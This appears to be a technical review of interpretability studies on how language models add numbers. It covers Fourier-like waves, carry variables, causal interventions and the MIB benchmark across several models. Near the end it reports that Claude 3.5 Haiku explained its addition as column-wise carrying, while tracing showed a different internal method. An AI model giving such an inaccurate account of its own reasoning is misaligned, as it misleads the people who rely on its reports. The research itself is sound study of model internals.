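Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* places the Clock and the bag of heuristics in two opposing camps, one algorithmic and one heuristic. The researchers behind the two accounts also see a disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues argue that waves give only a partial view, because many other features also contribute to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark reply, in effect, that models may differ, pointing out that the top neurons in Llama 3 8B have activation patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J.

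The two sides are closer on what the state represents than this suggests. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 detects rough magnitude, and one that responds to even numbers detects the period-2 wave. To get 158, the model could combine the range from 150 to 180 with a rule for numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and then use another range to choose among them. This is the mixed account, but with many crude readings instead of two clean variables.

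The two accounts differ mainly in how regular the computation should be. If GPT-J rotates circles, the same procedure should work for every pair of numbers. A set of learned rules can miss some cases, and Nikankin and colleagues do find neurons that respond to most, but not all, of the inputs their rule covers. They also acknowledge that they chose the rules by looking for patterns that people can recognise. A neuron that responds to several waves at once might look like an imperfect rule, so the missed inputs don't show which account is right.

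### Adding months as if they were numbers

Feucht and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how Llama-3.1-8B uses these waves. They compared ordinary sums with questions about weekdays, hours and months, including the earlier example of which month is six months after August.

They used DAS to look for three variables at the last position: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping eight directions changed the starting month as intended in 93% of tests, and swapping another eight changed the number of months in 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while eight directions controlled the answer with 85% accuracy. This suggests that the MLP does the addition.

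The evidence for where the addition happens is weaker for plain sums than for months. After the same MLP, 16 directions control the answer in 97% of tests, but before it, the best subspaces for the two inputs do so in only 62% and 64%. The two numbers are apparently already somewhat mixed together before the MLP.

If Llama adds months with the same mechanism it uses to add numbers, a state from one task should work in the other. Feucht and colleagues took the state from "6+8=" and patched it into a question about months, replacing only the directions that DAS had found for the two answers. The model printed February, the 14th month counting from January. Patches like this worked about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly.

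In the reverse patch, moving the state from "six months after August" into a sum made the model print 14, whereas a calculation that had already wrapped around the year would have given 2. Questions with the same final month but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers. Even when Llama got a question about months wrong, the patch recovered the correct total in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

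Weekdays were messier. The results lined up only when Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5, and they don't claim to know why.

### The +100 echo

When Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into a sum, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. Occasionally, an answer 100 too high was even more probable than the right total. The same pattern appeared with weekdays and hours.

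This is hard to explain if the patch transfers one whole magnitude. A position near 14 on a number line should make 13 and 15 the main competitors, and 114 should be no more likely than 90 or 130. A partial transfer doesn't explain it either. If the base answer were 70, moving part of the way to 14 could give 40, but not 114.

Waves explain why the echo comes at 100. All the periods that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. The period-100 wave isn't necessary, because the other five together also take 100 steps to repeat. Its directions overlap, only in the addition task, with those that control the answer. A model with only the three shortest waves would also confuse 14 with 24.

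The digit-wise account can explain the echo too. If the patch transfers a tens digit of 1 and a units digit of 4 but no hundreds digit, both 14 and 114 are possible. Feucht and colleagues give a similar explanation, suggesting that Llama never needs the hundreds place when it counts months, because the totals are small. The echo is strong evidence against a single number line, but not against the digit-wise account. For the mixed account to hold, the rough magnitude in the patched state must wrap around at 100.

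### Steering with waves

Feucht and colleagues also set the waves directly. They trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of each period from the state in ordinary sums. For a question about months, they then moved the state so that the probes would read the angle of a chosen total $n'$. If $s$ and $c$ are the sine and cosine readings for period $T$, the edit changes them to

$$(s', c') = \alpha\, r \left(\sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right), \qquad r = \sqrt{s^2 + c^2}$$

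For "four months after March", the total is 7, so setting the waves to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average over many prompts, such edits moved probability to the intended answer in all four tasks, even though the probes were trained only on sums. Since directions learned from sums can also control answers about months, the two tasks probably share them.

However, the edits used $\alpha = 10$, which makes each wave ten times its original length. Levy and Geva's digit flips have the same weakness, since they needed a factor of 19. The results also varied a lot between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the waves at layer 18 may not fully override what the later layers compute.

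The edit also cannot distinguish between the digit and magnitude accounts. It sets every wave to the same target number, so the last digit and the rough size change together, and both accounts predict the same answer. Setting only the waves of period 2, 5 and 10 would swap the last digit alone, and the accounts would then predict different answers.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To see how the MLP in layer 18 produces the waves, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output points largely into the DAS subspace for the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed their threshold. Setting these 28 to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%.

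The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron in the period-5 group, for example, responds in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and writes to the period-5 wave. Each neuron adds an arrow on its group's circle, and only the sum of these arrows points at roughly the right angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum in each group points roughly to where 22 should be on that group's circle.

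This comes closer to the step missing from the Clock. In the task about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a reading that depends mainly on the starting time by one that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The trigonometric identity requires this kind of product. But for plain sums, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both readings, so Feucht and colleagues haven't isolated the identity there either.

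Grouping by period seems to favour waves over digits, since a column-by-column adder should have one group for the units and another for the tens. But the periods themselves seem to reflect decimal digits. They are 2, 5 and 10, and ten times those numbers, 20, 50 and 100. The parity of the tens digit repeats every 20 numbers, its remainder after division by 5 repeats every 50, and the digit itself repeats every 100. A model that described each digit by these three properties would have exactly these six periods.

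The digit-wise and mixed accounts differ on the shape of the long waves. On the digit-wise account, a period-20 neuron should respond equally to 40 and 49 and then change abruptly at 50, whereas on the mixed account its response should change gradually. A good fit to a sine wave doesn't rule out the abrupt version, because a square wave that switches every ten numbers shares about 81% of its variance with the best-fitting sine of period 20. Feucht and colleagues also seem to have captured the long waves least well. With only the 28 neurons active, most of the errors involved large numbers, and they suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

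### A model that doesn't rely on its waves

All the models in these experiments treat a two-digit number as one token. In October 2026, Juan and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma 4 12B, which splits numbers into digits, and found that waves matter much less in Gemma.

They began with the subspace that DAS finds for the answer, which has 16 directions in Llama and 22 in Gemma. Then they rotated the axes within it, which leaves the subspace unchanged but sorts its directions from most to least wave-like. If the columns of $R$ span the DAS subspace and those of $F$ span the waves, they calculate

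$$F^T R = U \Sigma V^T, \qquad q_i = R v_i$$

The values in $\Sigma$ are the cosines of the angles between matched directions in the two subspaces, so the $q_i$ with the largest values are closest to the waves. Juan and colleagues swapped these directions between runs, starting with either the closest or the farthest, and counted how often the model generated the complete new answer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
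|---|---|---|
| Effect recovered by the 11 most wave-like directions | 84% | 23% |
| Effect recovered by the rest | little (5 directions) | 7% (11 directions) |
| Average squared cosine with the waves | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Success when setting the waves directly | 52% | about 5% |

When the two parts of Gemma's subspace are swapped separately, their effects add up to only 30%, although swapping both together gives the full effect. This can happen because an answer counts only if every digit is right, so swapping one part alone can fail when the answer depends on both.

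The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because 11 directions are 69% of Llama's subspace but only half of Gemma's. Even 11 random directions from each subspace would probably recover more in Llama than in Gemma. The directions that Juan and colleagues call wave-like are also far from pure waves, since a squared cosine of 13.1% corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. The 84% therefore doesn't mean that waves alone recover 84% in Llama.

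Setting the waves directly avoids both problems, and the gap between Llama and Gemma is just as wide with this method. In Llama, setting them made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases. In Gemma, the success rate stayed near chance at every relevant layer and position that Juan and colleagues tried, so the failure is unlikely to be due to editing the wrong place.

Gemma's states for sums and differences form a clear period-10 circle in the late layers, but the model doesn't depend much on that geometry. Someone who looked only at the geometry would wrongly expect Gemma to work like Llama.

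Juan and colleagues take the result to mean that newer multimodal models spread numbers over more directions. Tokenisation is at least as plausible an explanation. Llama has to distinguish 95 from every other whole number in one step, and waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers are well suited to this. Gemma has to produce only the 9 at first, and the short waves don't help with that. Kantamneni and Tegmark warned in 2025 that a model with single-digit tokens, such as Gemma 2 9B, would need additional algorithms to put the digits together.

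## Searching for the carry

Column addition needs a carry, since the 9 in 36 + 59 = 95 depends on the 1 carried from 6 + 9. Adding on waves doesn't need one, and neither does the mixed account, because its rough magnitude already includes the extra ten. A carry variable is therefore the clearest sign of column-by-column addition an experimenter could find in a model. When two numbers are added, the carry is either 0 or 1 and depends only on the columns to its right. Changing it should move the next digit by exactly one and leave the last digit unchanged.

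### How the next digit can pass for a carry

Suppose the base is 52 + 34 = 86, which has no carry, and the source is 57 + 36 = 93, where 7 + 6 = 13 carries a 1. The experimenter swaps some directions that seem to hold the carry. If they hold it, the tens column becomes 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 and the model prints 96. But the directions might hold the finished tens digit of the answer. The source's tens digit is 9, so copying it into the base also gives 96. Even a perfect score on thousands of pairs like this would not show whether the swap had copied the carry or the tens digit.

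The source 17 + 26 = 43 distinguishes copying the carry from copying the tens digit. This sum also carries, so copying the carry still gives 96, but its tens digit is 4, so copying the tens digit gives 46.

| What the swap copies | Source 57 + 36 | Source 17 + 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | 96 | 96 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 96 | 46 |
| Rough magnitude, on the mixed account | 96 | 46 |
| Total of the units column (13) | 93 | 93 |
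| Whole answer | 93 | 43 |

The mixed account has no carry, but it also predicts 96 for the first source, because 96 is the number ending in 6 that is nearest to 93.

The confusion arises whenever the tens digits of the two numbers have the same sum in the base and the source, as with 5 + 3 here. The tens digits of the answers can then differ only because of the carry, so the carry and the answer's tens digit are perfectly correlated. But an experimenter who wants pairs that differ in the carry and as little else as possible will end up with these pairs.

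### The benchmark's carry task

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller and colleagues, includes a task in which a method has to find the carry in two-digit sums, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They searched the residual stream at the last tokens of the second number and of the prompt. Half of their sources were random sums. The other half were controlled sums, which reversed the carry and kept much of the rest fixed.

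DAS, with 16 directions, did best in Llama. Its interchange intervention accuracy averaged 54% over the layers and reached 65% in the best one. In Gemma, it averaged 31% and peaked at 35%. Patching the whole state averaged 35% in Llama and 29% in Gemma.

These percentages should be compared with a baseline. Two random sums agree on the carry about half the time, and a swap between them should then change nothing. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 50% on the random pairs, 0% on the controlled pairs and 25% overall. A swap that copied the tens digit would get all the controlled pairs right and perhaps 10% of the random ones, or about 55% overall. Even the 65% could come from a swap that got every controlled pair right but only 30% of the random ones, which is below the 50% that doing nothing would score on random pairs.

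The paper's appendix supports this reading. On the controlled pairs, the carry seemed to appear at the last position in Llama's middle layers. Mueller and colleagues write that this is probably the tens digit of the answer, which correlates perfectly with the carry in those pairs. They describe the result on the random pairs as "a total failure".

One of their controlled examples is even less selective. The base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the base should give 82, which is also the source's answer, so transferring the entire answer would count as finding the carry. Their earlier example, 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, is much better, because removing the carry should give 32, while copying the source's tens digit would give 72.

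Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. A general fault in the method is less likely, since DAS did well on other tasks with the same Llama model, such as finding the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, where its best score was 91%. Still, sums may be harder to analyze this way than multiple-choice questions. In the same Llama model, Feucht and colleagues had only partial success in controlling the two numbers in a plain sum, although the model certainly needs both.

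### Swapping a units column that carries

*Modular Arithmetic* describes a different test, which uses the groups of MLP neurons that control single digits in Llama 3 8B. The base is 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and the source is 347 + 415 = 762, which has a carry because 7 + 5 = 12. The researchers replaced the units group's activations in the base with those from the source. If the units group also determines the carry, the model should print 582. If it determines only the last digit, the model should print 572.

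Across 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, and the one with the carry gained much less. The same pattern held one column to the left. When 347 + 482 = 829 was the source for the tens group, 528 gained more probability than 628.

They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. That may be true, but the way they chose the neurons made this outcome likely. They selected each group using only sums without carries. A neuron that responds only when a column adds up to 10 or more would have been inactive in all of those sums, so it could not have been selected.

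The result is evidence against the idea that Llama finishes the units column first and then passes the carry to the tens. The swap covered about ten layers, starting where the numbers reach the last position, so if the tens column depended on the units group for its carry, it would have received the new one. Llama's tens digit seems to get its carry from the original numbers, in parallel with the calculation of the last digit.

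It is also the best evidence so far against the mixed account in this model. Given a rough magnitude near 578 and a last digit of 2, the mixed account predicts 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. The earlier units swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* rarely separated the accounts, but large differences between last digits are much more common when only the source carries. If the digits are evenly spread and the two sums share one number, as they do here, the last digits differ by 6 or more in 42% of pairs and by exactly 5 in another 15%. Under the mixed account, the model would then print answers like 582 about as often as answers like 572, but Llama strongly favoured those like 572.

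The researchers published only average probabilities, so the swap may have worked mainly on pairs with similar last digits, where the two accounts agree. Sorting the 200 pairs by the difference between their last digits would show whether it did.

### A search in written-out addition

The most thorough recent search for a carry also failed. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training. Dalton compared the finished model with a version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. In this study, the model writes out the addition rather than answering in one step. It often works column by column and may note in words that a column gives a 2 and a carry of 1.

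Dalton used Boundless DAS, the version that also learns how many directions to swap. The two sums in each pair used four-digit numbers and differed in the carry into the tens or hundreds column. The digit before that column was the same in both sums, and changing the carry affected only one digit of the answer. Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 to choose among four layers and two positions, and tested the chosen subspace on 64 new pairs.

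| | After fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions swapped (of 4,096) | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The exact scores correspond to one pair and eight pairs out of 64. The swap mostly left the target digit unchanged in the finished model, while in the earlier version it often changed other digits instead. The subspaces also have about 2,100 directions, enough for a swap to fit 1,024 training pairs without capturing anything general. If the tens-digit confusion affected these pairs too, it could only have raised the scores, so it doesn't explain the failure.

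Dalton also tried two simpler interventions. The first used linear probes, which identified the carry correctly 71% to 74% of the time at the end of the prompt, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Pushing a state along a probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions. The second replaced the whole state at layer 27 of 32, at the eight tokens just before the model worked on the target column. This preserved the other digits in 92% of cases but never produced the predicted answer.

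A failed search shows only that the tested directions, at the tested layers and positions, do not control the carry as the causal model requires. The language model might still use carries when it adds. As Dalton points out, a carry might be spread over several tokens or layers or take a non-linear form, and the search might have missed a subspace that works.

Another explanation is that once the model has written "carry of 1", later layers can read the carry from those words, even if the experimenter changes the state next to the target column. Yan's early-layer patches at the last position of Llama 3 8B failed for a similar reason. Some of Dalton's other results fit this explanation. Blocking attention to the sentence that uses a carry disrupted the finished model's answers only slightly more than blocking a random sentence did. Also blocking the previous sentence, which usually states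 the carry, did more damage than blocking a random pair of sentences. But it changed other digits too, so the damage may not be due to the carry alone.

The search therefore failed in a model that can write its carries down, so it is hard to treat a similar failure in a model that answers in one step as evidence that that model has no carries. Running the same search for something the state must contain, such as the digits of the column the model is about to add, would help show whether the method can succeed in this setting.

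### Carries in small models

Carries are clearest in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained one to add five-digit numbers and then disabled all its attention heads at one step at a time. From a certain step on, this mainly caused errors in the digit the model was about to write, so the model apparently calculated each digit just before it was needed. Quirke and Barez divide the calculation into small tasks, including adding a pair of digits and dropping any ten, and determining whether the pair produces a carry.

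Their one-layer model could handle 45 + 46 = 91, where a carry moves one column, but failed when a carry passed through two or more. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 depends on the carry from 5 + 8 in the last column, because the other two columns each add up to 9. In Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, later models solve this by sorting digit pairs into three types. A pair such as 6 + 7 always carries, 2 + 3 never does, and 5 + 4 carries only if it receives a carry. The models then resolve the uncertain pairs over several tokens.

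Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in two-layer models. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need an extra 1, and the MLP adds it.

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to carry. But the models received each digit as a separate token and were trained on little besides arithmetic, so column addition was a natural solution. A large language model that receives 36 as a single token and is trained on general text might well learn a different method. Kruthoff reports only suggestive evidence for the same carrying mechanism in three language models with seven billion parameters each.

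### One digit ahead

A language model that writes one digit at a time has a special problem with carries. It has to write the leftmost digit first, although that digit may depend on columns that it won't write until later. According to *The Lookahead Limitation*, such models look only one column ahead. If $t_{i-1}$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that this column could itself receive, the model's estimate of the carry is one of two values:

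$$\hat{c}_i \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

When adding two numbers, the largest possible carry, $c_{\max}$, is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the column carries whether or not it receives a 1 from the units. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the column carries only if the units column does. Under the proposed rule, the model guesses whether there is a carry in cases like the second.

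The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using 100 sums for each kind of carry. As the rule predicts, errors in the first digit were concentrated in sums whose tens digits add up to 9, such as 246 + 155 and 256 + 142.

The overall accuracy fits less well. The researchers calculate that a model following the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. In fact, 10 of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9, the most common total, so the correct figure is about 95%. Mistral (94.0%) and Gemma 2 2B (92.2%) are just below this. Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%, so it was wrong on at most about 12% of the uncertain sums. Guessing would be wrong on half of them, so the larger model must often use the units column too.

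For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that had missed the carry and written 3 as the first digit tended to complete the answer as 391, although correct digits in the other two columns would have given 301. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that had written 4 first tended to complete the answer as 400. In both cases the later digits brought the answer close to the correct one, as if the model also represented the sum's approximate size.

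Llama 3 has the same limitation, even though it writes three digits at once. With six-digit numbers, its answer takes two tokens, and the first may need a carry from the second. Llama handled this well when the hundreds digits alone produced the carry. When the carry started in the tens and had to pass through hundreds digits that add up to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634, accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply. The same thing happened in the 70-billion-parameter version.

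*The Lookahead Limitation* also contains the best causal evidence for a carry in a large language model. The researchers repeated the tens swap from *Modular Arithmetic* in Gemma 2 9B, replacing the tens group in layers 28 to 31 while the model was preparing to write the hundreds digit. In one pair, the base was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 347 + 482 = 829, so a carry from the tens should change the hundreds digit from 5 to 6. Across 200 pairs, the probability of the base's digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

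This avoids the confusion in the benchmark's controlled pairs. The source's own hundreds digit is 8, so copying it would have raised the probability of 8. A partial move from 5 towards 8 is also an unlikely explanation, because almost all of the lost probability went to the digit exactly one higher.

The same kind of swap failed to transfer a carry in Llama 3 8B, probably because the two models split numbers into tokens differently. At this step, the tens column affects Gemma's correct output only through its carry, so Gemma's tens group can specialise in the carry. Llama's token also includes the tens digit itself, and its tens group seems to supply that digit and little else.

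### Attention heads that fetch the carry

In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced how this information reaches the digit that needs it. They studied Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which all split numbers into digits, and changed what a single attention head reads from a single digit. For example, if a head reads an 8 in place of the 2 in 12 when the problem is 43 + 12 = 55, the units column becomes 3 + 8 = 11, and the first digit of the answer should change from 5 to 6.

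In Mistral, changing one head in the middle layers could raise the probability of the carried digit by about 50 percentage points, but only when the carry came from the next column. When the carry had to pass through one more column, the largest effect was about 2 points.

Wang and colleagues describe the heads as passing on carry information, but one of their checks suggests that the heads pass on digits. They repeated the experiment with pairs in which neither sum has a carry, such as 43 + 12 and 40 + 18, and found similar heads. The second sum has no carry to copy. Its 8 produces a carry only when the model combines it with the 3 from the first sum, so the model must work out the carry after the head has read the digit. The attention patterns are consistent with this, since the heads attend to both digits of the next column.

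To test whether the models need these heads, Wang and colleagues stopped the two most important ones from attending to the next column. These are the accuracies on sums where the carry moves one column:

| Model | Intact | Two heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

In most of the new errors, the affected digit was one too low, as it would be in column addition without the carry. So these models seem to add a column's digits in one place and add the carry in another.

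Strengthening the heads can also improve accuracy on long sums. Wang and colleagues adjusted the attention of a few heads as Mistral wrote each digit, and its accuracy on sums of 20-digit numbers rose from 2% to 38%. But their procedure uses the two numbers to calculate where each carry starts. It blocks the heads if a column should receive no carry, and increases their attention to the column where the carry began if a carry arrives from several columns away. The improvement therefore shows that Mistral can use a carry when its attention is directed to the right column, but not that it can find that column on its own, which is the hard part of a long carry. Much of the remaining error came from adding digits in the wrong columns, which the procedure doesn't address.

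A model can learn to find where a carry starts with more training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on sums with long carries, and a new pair of attention heads appeared. One seems to detect which columns can pass a carry on, and the other attends directly to the column where the carry starts. On carries that travel ten columns, disabling both heads cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, about what guessing between a carry and no carry would give. The fine-tuned model's accuracy still fell sharply on carries longer than those in its training data.

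### The carry as a small magnitude

All of these swaps replace a column that carries with one that doesn't, or the reverse. They would work equally well if the model did not hold a 0 or a 1 but a graded amount, such as 1.3, and rounded it down later. As noted earlier, Wen and colleagues explain Qwen3-4B's errors in this way. Their carry potential at position $p$, counting positions from the left of a $P$-digit answer, is

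$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j=1}^{P-1-p} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the total of the input digits in the column $j$ places to the right. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the digit is 6, and the answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues assume that the noise in the model's estimate is normally distributed, with a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the chance of an error is

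$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term covers lost carries and the second invented ones. With the fitted noise of 0.05, a potential of 1.02 leads to an error about 34% of the time, and one of 1.51 almost never does. The formula accounts for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors, which peaks when the potential is near a whole number.

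A model that looked only one column ahead would also make errors near whole numbers. When the next column adds up to 9, the potential is between 0.9 and 1.2, and such a model would have to guess throughout that range. With noise of 0.05, by contrast, the model should be wrong about 2% of the time at 0.90 but 42% of the time at 0.99, and those potentials differ only because of columns further to the right. If the fitted noise level is correct, Qwen3-4B takes some account of those columns, though imprecisely. Comparing error rates only among sums whose next column adds up to 9 would test this more directly.

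Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry by steering. They took last-layer states from cases where the column's own digits add up to a number ending in 3, so the model writes 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They averaged the states for each carry and moved individual states along the line between the two averages, which shifted the model's preference between 4 and 5. States from carry errors switched after a push of about 0.1 to 0.3 units, while those from correct answers needed about 0.5.

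This experiment has the same flaw as the benchmark's controlled pairs, because the two averages differ in the digit that the model writes as well as in the carry. The last layer is also too late to test the carry, because only a rescaling step and the output matrix follow it, leaving no layer to add a changed carry to the column. The steering must work by making the state more like one that produces a 5. The model is presumably less certain when it makes a mistake, which would explain why correct answers need stronger steering.

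A better test would apply the same direction in an earlier layer, to a column with different digits. A carry direction should turn a 7 into an 8, while a direction for the digit 5 should turn the 7 into a 5 or do nothing useful.

In their last experiment, Wen and colleagues compared how well the state preserves the column sums and the carries. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column's total and another to read the carry potential, then calculated the answer's digit from the two readings. The result was right 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true column sum for the first reading raised accuracy to 90.5%, and substituting the true carry for the second raised it to 96.0%.

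The carry is therefore the weaker of the two readings, which fits a model that adds the digits within a column almost exactly but only estimates the incoming carry. However, the substitutions happen outside the network, so they measure what probes can recover, not what the model uses. Another probe, trained to read the carry directly as 0, 1 or 2, was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the rounded potential. By the last layer, at least, the whole-number carry is easier to read than the graded potential that supposedly produces it.

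## Testing whether a rough answer comes first

A rough size and an exact last digit together determine a sum. Some descriptions of how models add also include an order, in which the model estimates the answer first and then refines it. These descriptions combine three claims: that separate rough and exact parts exist, that they work in parallel, and that the rough part comes first and the model then refines it. The last two partly conflict, because an exact part that builds on the rough one doesn't work independently of it.

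An experimenter has to damage the rough and exact parts in turn to show that they are separate. For 36 + 59, damaging the rough part should produce answers such as 75 or 115, which still end in 5, while damaging the exact part should produce answers such as 93 or 97, which are still close to 95. Both results are necessary because either one alone might only show that one part of the answer is more fragile than the other.

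If the two parts work in parallel, neither depends on the other. Damaging the part that computes the rough answer should then leave the network's internal representation of the last digit unchanged, and damaging the last-digit part should not affect the representation of the rough answer.

If the network refines a rough answer, swapping the rough part should start to affect the answer at an earlier layer than swapping the last digit does, and later layers should build on the rough value. Suppose the network's estimate for 36 + 59 is 92, and an experimenter lowers it to 88. If later layers refine the estimate by adding 3, the answer becomes 91. If they combine it with a separately computed last digit, 5, the answer becomes 85, the nearest number to 88 that ends in 5. An unchanged answer of 95 would be harder to interpret, because later layers might have recomputed the correction or not used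 the lowered estimate.

### Removing long or short waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, ran an early version of the damage test. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7% of new sums right. Each of the two numbers was at most 260, and every possible answer was a single token.

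The output matrix can convert whatever an attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream into a score for each number from 0 to 520. These scores can be split into waves along the number line. For the answer 108, a long wave raises the scores of a broad range of numbers around 108, while a wave of period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers. The researchers replaced each block's output with the closest vector whose scores contain no waves of the chosen periods. They set the boundary between long and short waves at a period of 520/50 = 10.4, so the period-10 wave, which fixes the last digit, counts as short.

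| Blocks filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The rough size therefore comes almost entirely from the MLPs. The last digit comes mainly from attention, but the MLPs also contribute some of it, since removing short waves from both does much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

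The errors are more informative than the accuracies. With the long waves removed from the MLPs, every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100. With the short waves removed from attention, every wrong answer was off by less than 6. We would expect both results if separate parts of the model computed the answer's rough size and its last digit.

The small errors also give some support to the mixed account over the digit-wise one. If the filter had replaced a separate units digit with a random one, about 22% of the wrong answers would have been off by 6 or more. The digit-wise account could still explain the small errors if the filter only blurred the units digit, so that the model confused it with nearby digits. Distinguishing the two accounts would require knowing how often the errors crossed a ten, as in 111 instead of 108.

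Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping only one wave at a time. With only the period-2 wave, the model got the parity of the answer right 99.6% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, it got the exact answer about 3.5% of the time, and its answers were normally distributed around the correct one. That accuracy implies a typical error of about 11. With this wave alone, the model would therefore come within 5 of the sum only about a third of the time, so the rough part must also depend on other long waves.

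Removing the long waves left the last digit correct, so the network doesn't seem to derive the last digit from them. However, the filter removes only what the output matrix can read. A magnitude stored along other directions would remain, and later layers could still use it.

The researchers base their claim that the model approximates first and then refines on the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to intermediate states to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the top answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. The filters can't show whether the approximation comes first, because the researchers applied the same ones in every layer.

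Some of this gap is built into the scoring. Every exact answer is also within 10, so the looser score can never be lower than the strict one, and it will tend to rise first if answers improve gradually. It would be fairer to compare the looser score with the share of answers whose last digit is correct. If that share stayed near the chance level of 10% while the answers were already close, the rough size would be readable first. That still wouldn't show that later layers used it.

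The same paper contains a result more favourable to the plain magnitude account. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL only on addition, starting from random weights, it showed no distinct short waves. It still got 94.4% of new sums right, and every answer was within 2 of the correct one. If the errors are normally distributed, that accuracy requires a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale that runs to 520. A magnitude scale can therefore be fine enough for mostly exact answers, at least in a network trained only to add.

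A model that has learned from text has less need for such a fine scale, because its number embeddings already contain short waves. The researchers showed that these embeddings help by training the 12-layer GPT-2-small on addition. The model reached 54% accuracy when all its weights started out random, and 100% when it used fixed embeddings from the pretrained model and only the other weights started out random.

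### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of millions of *features*, units each active on only a small share of inputs. To see what a feature responds to, they plotted its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They then calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others and grouped similar features by hand.

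One pathway handles the rough size. Features for adding something near 57 feed into features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feed into features for a sum near 92. Another pathway handles the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into features for adding a 6 and a 9, which feed into features for a sum ending in 5. There are also features of intermediate precision. The pathways join late in the network, where a sum near 92 that ends in 5 gives 95.

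Claude gave a different explanation when asked how it got 95. It described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features as before.

The researchers tested the traced pathways by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time and measuring the effect on the others. Reversing the last-digit features of either input suppressed the rest of the last-digit pathway but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Reversing the rough features of either input suppressed the rough pathway and did not affect the last-digit pathway.

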